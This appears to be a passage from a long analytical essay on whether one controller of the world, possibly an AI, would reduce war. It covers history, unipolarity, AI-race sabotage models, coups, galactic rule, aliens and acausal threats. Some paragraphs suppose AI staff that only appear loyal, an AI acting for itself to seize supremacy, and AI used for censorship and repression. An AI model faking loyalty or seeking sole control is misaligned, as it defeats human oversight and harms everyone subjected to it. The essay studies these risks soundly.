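In *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2016) argue that a few decades of peace are weak evidence of change. A few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, and they are very far apart. If such wars happened at random, once a century on average, a gap of 80 years would still occur about 45 per cent of the time. Past averages can also hide the worst risks. Suppose a war that kills a billion people has a 5 per cent chance of happening in any century. It would add an average of 50 million deaths per century, but 19 centuries out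 of 20 would have no such war.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). He accepted that recent decades had been unusually peaceful but argued that chance could explain it, and that the peace would probably not last. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020), however, studied 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007 and found evidence that wars became less deadly around 1950. Because there have been so few very large wars, the answer depends heavily on the statistical model.

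If war has really declined, it did so without a world government, which counts against the claim that independent powers can't limit their own conflicts. Some people credit American dominance for the decline, but that dominance falls far short of control by one actor. If the long peace is mostly luck, the world is more dangerous than it has recently seemed, which strengthens the first premise of the case for a single controller.

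### Force, law and prosperity

States that became safer often gained overwhelming force, laws that people could rely on, and wealth at the same time. A single controller guarantees only the force. In Bronze Age Mesopotamia, royal power, courts and trade expanded during the same centuries, so researchers can't tell from skeletal remains which of them reduced violence. Medieval Oxford is more helpful for separating force from law, because the king's power reached both Oxford and London, but in Oxford the law did not apply to everyone.

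Prosperity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a low murder rate. Works in Progress gives murder rates of about 7 per 100,000 people a year for the United States, less than 2 for the United Kingdom and less than 1 for Singapore, all rich countries with strong governments. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania with no state and little wealth, had a violent death rate of 6.6, about the same as the United States.

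Singapore also shows that a country can have very little murder without much competition for power, since one party has governed it since independence. An unaccountable ruler might therefore keep the streets safe. But murder rates leave out most killings by governments, which Rummel tried to count. Hobbes's sovereign could protect people from their neighbours by punishing violence reliably, but protecting them from the government requires limits on its power, which Hobbes rules out.

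### Rulers without rivals

Almost every state in these studies had rivals outside its borders, which gave its rulers some reason to treat their subjects well. A king who needs taxes and soldiers loses both if too many people die or flee to a neighbouring kingdom. A controller with no rivals would not need soldiers to fight them, and if AIs did most of the work and policing, it might not need its subjects at all. How it treated them would therefore depend much more on its values than a king's treatment of his subjects did.

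Rivalry also made many states crueller. Governments conscripted their subjects, taxed them heavily and hunted for traitors because they feared a foreign enemy. A controller with no enemies would not have those reasons, so the historical record could make single control look either better or worse than it would be. The Mesopotamian kingdoms apparently turned their violence on outsiders. A universal authority would have no outsiders, so it would have to end the violence or direct it at its own people.

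Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is one of the closest historical cases to control by a single actor. Between 1638 and the 1850s, it had almost no war at home and little to fear from abroad. But more than 200 lords governed their own domains and kept their own soldiers, and the shoguns secured the lords' loyalty partly by holding their families hostage in the capital. American warships arrived in 1853 and forced Japan to open its ports. Fifteen years later, an alliance of domains overthrew the shogunate in a civil war.

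## Peace through dominance as a reason for seeking supremacy

The Tokugawa shoguns won power by defeating their rivals and then kept the peace for two centuries. Many others who wanted supremacy have defended it by pointing to the peace it would bring. Any assessment of that defence has to include the wars needed to gain supremacy. The fourth premise is that establishing a single controller causes smaller losses than it prevents.

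### From Rome to Kant

The Roman historian Tacitus wrote speeches for both sides of this argument. In his *Histories*, the general Cerialis tells Gauls who joined a revolt in AD 70 that Gaul was full of petty kings and wars until Rome took over. He argues that peace requires armies and armies are paid for with taxes, so the Gauls should put up with greedy rulers as they put up with bad weather. If they drive the Romans out, he warns, all the nations will go to war with each other.

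The reply, which is more famous, comes from Tacitus's *On Roman Imperialism*, an extract from the life of his father-in-law Agricola. In it, the British leader Calgacus speaks to his army before a battle that the Romans went on to win. He lists the tribute, the seized harvests, the conscripts sent abroad and the forced labour in forests and marshes, and says the Romans "make a solitude and call it peace". He adds that living far away is no protection, because remoteness makes the conquerors suspicious.

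Cerialis points to the wars that Rome prevented among the peoples it ruled, while Calgacus points to the conquest and what the conquered suffered afterwards. Any estimate of conflict losses should include the conquest, because leaving it out makes an empire look much better.

In the early fourteenth century, the poet Dante argued that the whole world needed one monarch. Any two princes may quarrel, and neither has to accept the other's judgment, so they need a third with authority over both. If the third has an equal, those two also need a judge, and so on until there is a ruler with no equal. Dante added that greed corrupts judges, and that a monarch whose realm ended only at the ocean would have nothing left to covet, unlike the king of Castile, who could covet neighboring Aragon.

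Dante's historical evidence was the reign of Augustus, because he believed all humanity was at peace then. The peace campaigner Swanson (2022) objects that this overlooks the people who were enslaved, tortured or killed.

The argument about judges shows that some disputes need a final authority, but a court or an assembly could serve as that authority as well as a king could. The argument about greed works only for rulers who want land, since someone who owned the whole Earth could still want worship, monuments or revenge.

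In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant wrote that every ruler would like to bring peace by subjecting the whole world. He thought the result would be worse than a world of separate states, even though separate states are always close to war. He argued that laws lose force as the territory they cover grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. He considered a world republic with binding laws the rational choice, but thought states would refuse to join one. He therefore proposed a voluntary federation of free states, which he admitted was second best because the danger of war would remain without binding laws.

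Kant's prediction of collapse depends on distance limiting how well a ruler can govern. On Earth, AIs that watched everyone and did the work of officials might remove that limit, and the despotism would then last. Between stars, the limit would return because orders would take years to arrive.

### The American atomic monopoly

From 1945 until August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. Several prominent people wanted it to use this advantage to impose a world order while it still could. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leader of the movement against nuclear weapons, left the fullest record of his reasons.

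Russell was writing his first article about the bomb three days after the destruction of Hiroshima when he learned of the attack on Nagasaki. In the article, which the Bertrand Russell Research Centre has republished, he hoped for an international authority that would control all uranium and own every bomb, but he expected both the United States and the Soviet Union to refuse. A less desirable plan was for the Americans to insist on disarmament everywhere except in their own country and close allies that shared their military secrets. He wrote that "if one or two wars were necessary, they would be brief."

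He thought there was little time. According to the news agency NZPA, he told an audience in Amsterdam in October 1947 to expect Soviet demands once the Soviet Union had a store of bombs, and said that a war after that would be the end of western Europe. In another speech, described in The Spectator (1947), he called resolutions outlawing the bomb futile and argued that only a world government with a monopoly of major weapons could stop countries from making atomic bombs in wartime.

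Scholars disagree about how close Russell came to recommending war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes three positions:

- The West should attack the Soviet Union now or soon.
- The West should threaten to attack unless the Soviet Union accepts international control, and it will probably give way.
- The West should make the same threat, although the Soviet Union will probably refuse.

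Perkins finds that Russell never advocated an immediate attack, and that from 1945 to 1947 he publicly supported a threat he expected to work. In March 1948, after a communist coup in Czechoslovakia, he offered no opinion on whether the threat would work. Two months later he wrote in a private letter that he did not think the Russians would "yield without war".

*Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* also argues that Russell meant the threat to prevent a war. But he acknowledged in a 1959 interview that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

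Russell's argument depends heavily on whether he expected the Soviet Union to give in to a threat. Suppose an early war would destroy 10 units of value and a later war, with bombs on both sides, would destroy 100. Starting the early war reduces the expected loss only if the later war is more than 10 per cent likely. If a threat has a 70 per cent chance of working and otherwise leads to the early war, its expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so making the threat is better than waiting if the later war is more than 3 per cent likely. Russell thought the later war was close to certain without a world government, so by his own estimates the case was overwhelming.

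The estimates were doubtful, though. Perkins accepts that Russell was wrong about how easily the United States could have won. If the early war would have destroyed 40, the two thresholds rise to 40 and 12 per cent. The calculation also leaves out what the winner would do next. In November 1948 Russell said that the Western alliance must impose itself on the world and stay uniquely powerful "until the world has been educated into a unified sanity", but he gave no date for that.

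Some proposals were gentler. Albert Einstein wanted to invite the Soviet Union into a world government and, if it refused, to start one without it and keep trying to bring it in. He would not have threatened war, but his plan would have left the Soviet Union free to build a bomb in the meantime.

The American government proposed the Baruch plan in 1946. As Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* explains, the United States would have handed its atomic capacity to an international agency, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would have given up their veto over atomic matters. Stalin saw that America's allies could then outvote him. The two sides also disagreed about who should go first. The Americans wanted inspections before they gave up their bombs, and the Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed before it accepted inspections. Either order would have required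 one side to make itself vulnerable and trust the other to follow through.

Russell had predicted that respect for international justice would stop the Americans from using force. Dialogue Review, drawing on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, adds that destroying some 20 Soviet cities would have done enormous human and moral harm, that the public might not have supported it, and that states rarely risk what they have for a chance at more. Perkins mentions secret Pentagon plans from these years for surprise nuclear attacks, but no president ordered one.

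The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. An arms race followed, along with wars in Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere that killed millions, but the two superpowers never fought the war Russell had expected. A monopoly can therefore end without the catastrophe its holder feared. This doesn't prove that Russell was wrong about the danger, because the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 nearly led to war, and we can't tell from a single history whether the chance of such a war was 3 per cent or 50.

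### Peace under one dominant state

The United States gained a different kind of supremacy when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Political scientists call a world with one great power unipolar. In *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009) stress that the word describes how resources are distributed, and that having the most resources does not mean controlling what others do. In 2006 the United States accounted for 46 per cent of the world's military spending, but it could not make every other country obey.

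Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that the United States' large lead in power favours peace. Great powers have often fought over which of them would lead, but no state could hope to defeat the United States in such a contest, so none would start one. Weaker states would do better to side with the United States than to arm against it. The United States also had the means and the motive to calm disputes among the other major powers. Once it took sides, everyone would know who was going to win, which removes one of the main reasons that bargaining fails. Wohlforth saw American withdrawal from world affairs as the main threat to this peace.

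Dominance can also reduce wasteful spending on arms, since unequal rivals tend to spend less on a contest than equal ones. American military spending fell from an average of nearly 10 per cent of output in 1950–70 to about 4 per cent in 2006, according to Ikenberry and colleagues. Economic growth explains part of the fall, but a country with an equally strong rival would have found it harder to spend so little.

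Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), agrees that a unipolar world has no wars between great powers, since it has only one, but argues that other kinds of war remain. During the Cold War, a small state that quarrelled with one superpower could look to the other for protection, but in a unipolar world it has no such protector. A small state that defies the superpower may try to acquire better weapons, because it can't be sure the superpower will leave it alone. The superpower sees those weapons as a challenge and may attack, even if it wants only to keep things as they are. If the superpower withdraws from a region instead, the states there may fight each other.

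Monteiro compared three periods, counting one "great-power year" for each year that each great power existed.

| | Several great powers (1816–1945) | Two (1946–89) | One (1990–2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Of these, at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |

These figures are limited evidence that dominance more than triples the time a great power spends at war, because the last column describes one country over 22 years. Of its 13 years at war, 11 came after the attacks of 11 September 2001, in Afghanistan and Iraq. From 1990 to 2000 the United States was at war in only two of those 11 years, or 18 per cent, the same share as for the great powers before 1945. The Cold War column also averages two very different countries. Counting Korea from 1950 to 1953 and Vietnam from 1965 to 1973, the United States was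 at war for 13 of those 44 years, about 30 per cent.

The table also counts a year of the Second World War the same as a year in which American aircraft bombed Serbia. In a review of Monteiro's article, Wohlforth (2012) called the measure "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He argued that by the usual measures, such as the number of wars or each person's risk of dying in one, the years since 1990 had been the most peaceful since the modern system of states took shape in the seventeenth century. He conceded that his own theory did not cover wars involving minor powers, and that it explained peace among major powers only if the United States chose to stay involved.

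Monteiro says the period is too short to test his theory. It is also too short to confirm Wohlforth's, since nuclear weapons, trade and the spread of democracy could each explain some of the peace. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine fits both theories. Wohlforth wrote in 1999 that his argument was weaker for conflicts between a second-rank power and a smaller state without close ties to the leader.

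Neither theory covers a world controlled by one actor. Monteiro excludes any state strong enough to control the external behaviour of all the others. His argument applies to a state that is stronger than every other but can't yet command them, a stage that any state on its way to complete control would pass through. During that stage, it would have strong incentives to disarm the countries that still defied it, while they would have strong incentives to arm.

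### Striking before a rival wins the AI race

Advanced AI could make the final step to supremacy much easier than it was in 1945. Dialogue Review describes a hypothetical technology that could disarm every other country without killing anyone or damaging anything. Such a technology would remove most of the reasons that held the Americans back. Even without it, those reasons might not apply to an AI acting for itself, which may not share people's reluctance to gamble and has no allies or factions to hold together.

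An easy final step to supremacy makes the years before it more dangerous, because rivals can see it coming. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's bargaining model to states racing towards superintelligence. Delaney thinks it more likely than not that a state that built one alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no one could resist it. Such a state could break any earlier promise without fear of punishment. A rival that expected this would have to either rely on the winner's goodwill to survive or act first.

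A rival may choose sabotage rather than war. Suppose it values its present independence at 100 and permanent subjection at 0. Let *d* be the chance that superintelligence gives the leader a decisive advantage, and *u* the chance that the leader uses it to subjugate others. Waiting is worth 100(1 − *du*) to the rival. Suppose sabotage would stop the leader but provoke retaliation that left the rival with 80, while a war would leave it with 40. The rival prefers sabotage to waiting if *du* is above 0.2, and prefers even war to waiting if *du* is above 0.6. If *d* and *u* are both one half, *du* is 0.25, so the rival would choose sabotage but not war.

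Two people who commented on Delaney's essay thought an attack less likely. One put *d* below 10 per cent, because a superintelligence would still struggle to destroy a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. With *d* at 10 per cent, the rival in the example does better to wait even if it is certain that the leader means to conquer it. The other thought that governments would feel less threatened than Delaney expects, because superintelligence would look like an ordinary commercial product whose military uses emerged gradually. If so, the leader might also gain control unopposed more easily.

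The leader could also protect its data centres better. If sabotage worked only half the time but brought the same retaliation whether or not it worked, *du* would have to exceed one third before the rival preferred sabotage to waiting. But it is much harder to see which programs run in a data centre than to count missiles from a satellite, so the rival may overestimate how close the leader is and act on a false alarm. Delaney thinks more openness about AI capabilities would probably reduce the risk, but could also alarm a country that discovers how far behind it is.

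The remaining way to prevent an attack is to make *u* small and prove it. Delaney suggests reliable lie detection for leaders who sign treaties, or an AI that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. A rival that trusted such an AI would much prefer a share of the new wealth to a nuclear war. But this assurance amounts to a promise never to take sole control, which a state that wants sole control can't honestly make, so its rivals keep their reason to attack. The fourth premise is therefore hardest to defend when the bid for control is open and the rivals are strong.

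### The case for an AI lead today

Governments and companies now make a milder version of the argument for supremacy. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, describes a race for global dominance in AI. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This argument is mainly about American interests and gives the rest of the world little reason to welcome the result.

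Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave more general reasons in a January 2025 essay on export controls. He argued that if China can't obtain millions of advanced chips, only the United States and its allies will have the most powerful models, at least for a time. Because AI can help to build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. If China does get the chips, both sides will have such models, and Amodei feared that China would put more of its effort into military uses and pull ahead. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a comfortable lead would also give its holder time to make AI safe. A lead has this benefit only if its holder is willing to slow down, and rivals can't know in advance that it will.

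*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, contains the main strategic objection to seeking supremacy. They expect rivals to respond to any bid for AI dominance with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and they propose making this threat explicit to deter such bids. They therefore oppose a crash programme to build superintelligence first, although they want the United States to stay competitive. Their proposal also relies on threats, so a false alarm could still start a conflict.

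A second objection is that a few people may end up controlling a country's lead. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a small group with control of the most advanced systems could use them to seize power, even in an established democracy, because it would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Even if a coalition of democracies won the lead for the sake of democracy, a few people inside one member country could end up ruling.

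China has objected to any monopoly on AI. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for cooperation on it. Whether sharing AI or racing to develop it suits a country also depends on whether that country is behind or ahead.

### Would the claimant accept a rival's dominance?

The argument for peace through dominance is convenient for whoever expects to dominate. A useful test is whether they would accept a rival's supremacy on the same grounds, because if peace is their reason, it shouldn't matter much who provides it.

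Dante does fairly well on this test. He was an exile from Florence, and the emperor he supported was a German king. Cerialis would probably not have welcomed a Gallic empire, however peaceful. In 1948 Russell dismissed submission to the Soviet Union as unthinkable, although a Soviet world government with a monopoly on atomic bombs would also have prevented nuclear war. By the late 1950s he thought even submission would be better than nuclear war, though he hoped to avoid both through disarmament. In the 1960s he came to see the United States, which he had once wanted to lead the world, as the main obstacle to peace.

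Someone who fails the test may still sincerely believe that their own side would rule far better, and they may be right. But then their case rests mostly on their values. Suppose a government rates shared power at 60, its own dominance at 90 and its rival's at 20, and the end of conflict is worth 10 points whoever rules. Of the 30 points the government hopes to gain by winning, 10 come from peace and 20 from its own values.

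If its rival has the mirror image of these preferences and each has an even chance of winning, each can expect an average of (90 + 20)/2 = 55 from a race, before counting any sabotage or war. Both would do better to share power at 60. But at these values a government prefers the race whenever it puts its own chance of winning above 57 per cent, and two rivals can easily both be that confident.

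## Conflict that a single controller would still face

Even if nobody on Earth could openly challenge it, a single controller could still face plotters among its own staff, disloyal governors in distant colonies, and civilizations it had never conquered. These possibilities count against the third premise of the case for a single controller, which is that peace follows once one actor wins the struggle for supremacy.

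### Coups and succession

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined how dictators lost power between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds left office by unconstitutional means, and members of their own regimes overthrew more than two-thirds of those, or over 40 per cent of all the dictators in the data. A ruler who had defeated every foreign enemy would still face this threat.

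Dictators still face conflict because they can't rule alone. They need generals, police chiefs and officials, who expect a share of power in return. No court can enforce that bargain, so these allies protect themselves mainly by being able to overthrow the dictator. Like a declining state facing a rising one, a general who expects to be purged next year has reason to attack now, before losing the power to do so.

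Between 1945 and 2015, leaders who took office irregularly, for instance by a coup, were more likely to lose it irregularly. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* reports that 158 of these 308 leaders (51 per cent) did so, compared with 14.5 per cent of the leaders who took office by regular means. Part of the gap probably reflects the countries involved, since a country with weak institutions is likely to have one coup after another.

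*The Rise Predicts the Fall* finds that non-democratic leaders who overthrew an entire regime with a strong, loyal coalition were substantially less likely to be ousted than those who took over by normal succession or a reshuffle among the elite. This is probably because their victory showed potential rivals how strong they were. Someone who had gained control of the whole world would have shown this more clearly than any ruler in history, but an heir who inherited the position would not have demonstrated any such strength.

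Loyal AI staff would remove much of this danger. If AIs that nobody can bribe or persuade to rebel do the work of soldiers, police and officials, the ruler does not need to share power with generals. But whoever can change the AIs' instructions then controls the whole government. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom may talk. If each of 50 plotters has an independent 5 per cent chance of betraying the plot, it stays secret about 8 per cent of the time. At the same rate, a plot by two engineers with access to the AIs' training would stay secret about 90 per cent of the time.

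The AIs might also have aims of their own and only appear loyal. A ruler who has replaced every human soldier and official with AIs would have nobody left to stop the AIs.

If the controller is a small group, its members may turn on one another. For example, if three rulers each hold a third of the world's resources, any two of them could seize the other's share and hold half each. The loser could then offer one of the winners slightly more than half to change sides, and this could repeat without end. Technology that made alliances permanent and verifiable would solve this problem, but rival powers could use the same technology to make peace without a single controller.

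Succession would be a problem even for a ruler that never died. An AI or an uploaded human would probably want to improve itself, and each major redesign would hand power to a somewhat different mind. The ruler would face the alignment problem again, because it would have to be sure that the new version kept the old aims.

### Resistance and repression

People who never accepted the controller may resist it, though AI could make resistance nearly hopeless. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that current or near-future systems could censor dissenting opinions automatically and use lie detectors to discourage forbidden thoughts. A controller with such tools might never fight a civil war, but repression also causes losses. Punishing a rebel is an executed threat if its only purpose is to keep others obedient. Surveillance and prisons also use resources that a deal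 with the opposition might have saved. A controller that spent 2.5 per cent of world output on watching its subjects would use as much as countries now spend on their armed forces.

If a single controller's subjects are too frightened to resist, the controller rarely has to punish anyone. Their misery is then a harm caused by the controller's values, and counting only losses from conflict would omit that misery, just as it would omit the deaths in Mao's famine.

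The resistance a controller faces depends on how much it wants. In his 2005 essay on singletons, Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that guaranteed security and did little else, so its subjects would hardly notice it in their daily lives. Few people would have a reason to fight it. But if it left them free to decide what to do with the future, it would barely be a single controller in the sense needed for the argument. A controller that wanted to use all the galaxies for its own projects would have to take them from everyone who had other plans, and those people would have a reason to resist.

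### Ruling across a galaxy

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years wide, so a question sent from one edge to the other would take about 100,000 years to arrive, and the answer would take just as long. Even a ruler at the centre would wait about 100,000 years for a reply from the edge, which is roughly a third of the time our species has existed.

Nobody can give useful orders at that distance. The controller would have to send out copies of itself, or agents with the same aims, and rely on them to stay loyal without supervision. Computers can copy information very accurately and check it for errors, so copies might keep the same aims for a very long time.

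A single controller's copies could still fight one another, even if their goals sound the same. Bostrom's 2024 draft points out that superintelligences that each want high reward for themselves do one another little good. To avoid such conflict, the controller would have to give its copies a goal that refers to the same thing wherever they are, such as making as many people happy as possible, anywhere. The copies would also learn different things and might redesign themselves to deal with local problems, so their values could drift.

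Even very rare changes in values would add up. If the galaxy has a million regions, and each region's governor has a one in 10 billion chance per year of adopting new values, one governor will adopt them every 10,000 years on average. About 20 will have done so in the time it takes to send a question across the galaxy and receive the answer.

The capital could not act against a rebel region in time, but the region's neighbours could. A million regions spread evenly across the galaxy would be about 90 light years apart, so the nearest loyal governors could learn of a rebellion within a century. They might still struggle to suppress it, because any advantage that defenders have in space also protects rebels. The governors would therefore do best to inspect one another regularly and catch changes early. Order would then depend much more on neighbours enforcing a shared code than on the original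 ruler.

In an online discussion of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, one participant suggested that a central government and its colonies could simulate each other well enough to know what the other wanted without communicating. Another doubted that anyone should rely on this for a civilization's long-term safety. Even if simulation helped loyal governors work out what the capital would want, it wouldn't prevent others from disobeying.

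The first participant also expected a superintelligence to take control before anyone settled other stars, and too quickly for many rogue settlers to escape. That would give a controller its best chance to prevent later wars, because it could choose every colonist's values before the first ship left.

### Meeting other civilizations

A single actor that controlled everything that came from Earth might still meet civilizations from elsewhere. The best-known estimate of when this could happen is in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), which starts from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early in the life of the universe.

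About 95 per cent of stars outlast the Sun, and some last roughly 2,000 times as long. Advanced life probably has to pass through several very unlikely stages of evolution, known as hard steps. If there are *n* of them, a planet's chance of completing them all within time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ, as long as that chance is small. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Most civilizations should therefore appear in the distant future, around long-lived stars.

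Hanson and colleagues explain humanity's early arrival by a deadline on when civilizations can appear. If some civilizations spread quickly and take over most of the universe, they leave no empty regions where later ones could appear. In that case, any civilization that sees an apparently empty universe must be early.

They call the civilizations that spread in this way "grabby". In their model, grabby civilizations:

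- appear at random, with a chance that rises as a power of the age of the universe;
- expand in every direction at the same speed;
- visibly change the regions they control;
- never give up territory unless another grabby civilization takes it.

The model has only three parameters. The power comes from estimates of the number of hard steps in Earth's history, with 6 as the middle value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range. The rate at which grabby civilizations appear is estimated by assuming that the present is a typical time for one to start. Hanson and colleagues conclude that these civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light, because astronomers haven't seen any. Slow ones would be visible as huge patches in the sky long before they arrived, but fast ones arrive soon after their light does.

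On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. If humanity's descendants also spread, they will meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilization ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, which is at most about 0.15 per cent of the 20 billion within humanity's reach. Other civilizations would therefore control most of the universe that humans could otherwise have settled, whoever ruled on Earth.

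The dates are much less certain than they look because they depend on treating humanity as a typical starting point for a grabby civilization, and nobody has observed another one. The puzzle also largely disappears if almost no small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. Hanson and colleagues consider this unlikely because life may be able to develop in many environments unlike Earth's, such as ocean-covered planets.

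The model doesn't predict whether two civilizations that meet will fight or keep peaceful borders. If defence has a large advantage between galaxies, most of each side's territory will be safe, but either side could still make threats about what it would do within its own territory.

A single controller could bargain better with aliens in some ways. Suppose two human powers, A and B, border an alien civilization. The aliens could seize territory worth 60 to B, but only by crossing A's space, so they offer A 20 for passage. A gains by accepting, but A and B together lose 40. A controller of both territories would refuse. A and B could also prevent the loss by forming an alliance, or B could outbid the aliens, but they would have to arrange this in time.

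Unity can also make a controller easier to extort. Schelling observed that a negotiator whose legislature must approve any deal can refuse concessions more convincingly than one who is free to agree. A controller that answers to nobody can't do this. An extortionist would also need to persuade only one decision-maker to gain a share of everything, whereas with many independent powers it could pressure only those that cared about what it threatened. A single controller therefore seems better placed to organise defence, but not necessarily to resist extortion.

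The amount of conflict also depends on the controller's aims. Bostrom notes that most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. A controller with such preferences could easily share the universe with its neighbours.

### Threats without contact

Some theorists worry about *acausal threats*, which are supposed threats between agents who cannot affect each other physically and only reason about each other's behaviour. The idea comes from a more optimistic one, that such agents could cooperate.

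*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) illustrates this kind of cooperation with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who can't communicate each choose between giving $2 to every other player and taking $5 for themselves. Whatever the others do, a player gets more by taking the $5. But each player gets $38 if everyone gives, and only $5 if everyone takes. A player who knows that the others think the same way can expect them to make the same choice, and so has a reason to give.

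Oesterheld applies this reasoning to a universe, or a collection of universes, large enough to contain many distant agents who think alike but want different things. Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. They could reduce it slightly further, or use the same resources to create art and happy societies that distant agents would value a hundred times as much. If they create the art and happy societies, it becomes more likely that similar reasoners elsewhere, some of whom care mostly about art, will reduce suffering in their own regions. Nobody needs to send a message or check that the others have cooperated.

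Threats might work in a similar way. A distant AI could work out that a particular controller would make concessions to prevent suffering, and resolve to fill its own galaxy with suffering unless the controller did what it wanted. The AI would never send a demand, so the controller would learn of the threat only by inferring that such an AI probably existed. In another version, the AI simulates copies of the controller and harms any that disobey. The real controller can't tell whether it is a copy, so it has a selfish reason to obey.

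The agents do not need to predict each other perfectly. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains that two agents' choices can be linked whenever one knows something about how the other makes decisions and acts on that knowledge. A controller that considered only the physical effects of its own actions would ignore acausal threats, but it would also miss the gains from Oesterheld's kind of cooperation.

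The controller could respond by refusing to give in to any such threat. An AI that can predict the controller well enough to threaten it should also be able to predict that the controller will refuse. This doesn't rule out threats from an AI that committed to its threat before making the prediction. The same problem arises in ordinary commitment races.

The other main reply is that the controller has no evidence that anyone has committed to carrying out the threat. The AI would benefit most if the controller believed the threat and the AI then avoided the effort of carrying it out. A reader of Raemon's *Worrying less about acausal extortion* objected that carrying out the threat might make targets more likely to obey. But this works only if targets can predict the AI well enough to tell a real threat from a bluff. Raemon argues that humans can't do this, and would want at least a planet-sized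 brain before trying.

This is good reassurance for people today, but it might not apply to a superintelligent controller with a planet-sized brain. One commenter on Raemon's essay accepted that these threats probably don't work on humans but still worried about what would happen once advanced AI existed. But even a very capable controller would have to consider many possible threateners with incompatible demands, and giving in to one would give the others a reason to try.

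Andrew Critch's *Acausal normalcy* argues that people worry too much about deals and threats between two particular agents. Simulating another civilization takes a lot of computation, and if two civilizations simulate each other, the simulations may never finish. Critch proposes using short logical proofs instead of simulations. Let *x* be the statement that everyone cooperates. If the agents are designed so that *x* holds whenever they can prove "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true", then *x* follows in six lines of logic, with no endless loop.

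Critch expects distant civilizations to use this kind of reasoning mainly to agree on general norms, such as not entering another's territory without consent. Such norms would discourage extortion, but a reader asked why an extremely powerful civilization would cooperate with weaker ones. Critch does not expect AIs to discover and obey the norms automatically.

If Bostrom's "cosmic host" exists, distant agents could also influence what happens here. The host is whatever beings have the most influence at the largest scale, which might be advanced civilizations, the creators of a simulation we live in, or gods. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because any one of several hypotheses, including an infinite universe, would be enough. Its members could influence regions they can't reach by predicting what agents there will do and rewarding or punishing them through things those agents care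 about elsewhere.

Bostrom hopes that this would support norms of cooperation, and advises humanity to build a superintelligence that respects those norms and doesn't insist on imposing its own values. But members of the cosmic host might be in conflict with one another, and a system of rewards could also be used for extortion. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea depends on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences and aliens would want. There is little other research on the question, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, no longer treats this kind of cooperation as a research priority.

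It is therefore very uncertain whether acausal threats would ever matter. If they did, putting one actor in control wouldn't remove the agents who might make them, but it would expose all resources to a single decision-maker's mistake. Suppose any decision-maker has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly giving up half its resources to a threatener. A single controller then has a 1 per cent chance of losing half of everything, which is an average loss of 0.5 per cent. With 100 independent powers of equal size, the average loss is the same, but the chance that they all make the mistake is practically zero.

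Many powers may be worse than one if the mistake leads to a threat being carried out, because there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 makes it. On moral views that count bad things separately, a single terrible star system may be enough to ruin the future. With a single controller, only one actor can make the mistake, and without rivals on Earth it can take its time before committing to anything. But if the 100 powers all rely on copies of the same AI, they will tend to make the same mistake, and spreading power among them gives little protection.

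### What centralization would save

A single controller would largely end wars, arms races and extortion between powers on Earth, since no independent powers would be left. Some of that conflict would move inside the regime, where factions would compete for control of its AIs and the controller would spend resources watching its subjects. In a galaxy-wide civilization, some of it would move to the colonies. Conflict with aliens and acausal threats would remain.

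A single controller would therefore save less than the total conflict loss in a multipolar future. For example, suppose independent powers would lose 15 per cent of attainable value in conflicts with one another and 5 per cent in conflicts with outsiders. Suppose also that a controller would avoid the first loss but lose 4 per cent to plots and repression, and still lose 5 per cent to outsiders. It would then save 11 per cent instead of 20.

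The third premise is most plausible in the solar system, where the controller's orders would arrive within hours and its AIs could watch everyone. Independent powers would also be most dangerous to one another there.

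## Preventing conflict while power stays shared

Critics of the case for a single controller can argue that preventing wars and threats between rival powers may require a common enforcer but doesn't obviously require common values. A city's police, for example, protect people of different religions from one another without making them share a religion. If the same is possible among rival powers, the case for a single controller rests on a false choice between living with conflict and letting one actor decide what the future is for.

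Rivals also have a reason to seek such an arrangement. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents competing for power may each expect to gain more from a compromise than from a winner-take-all fight. However, it is hard to find a compromise that keeps the peace and that none of them can use to conquer the others.

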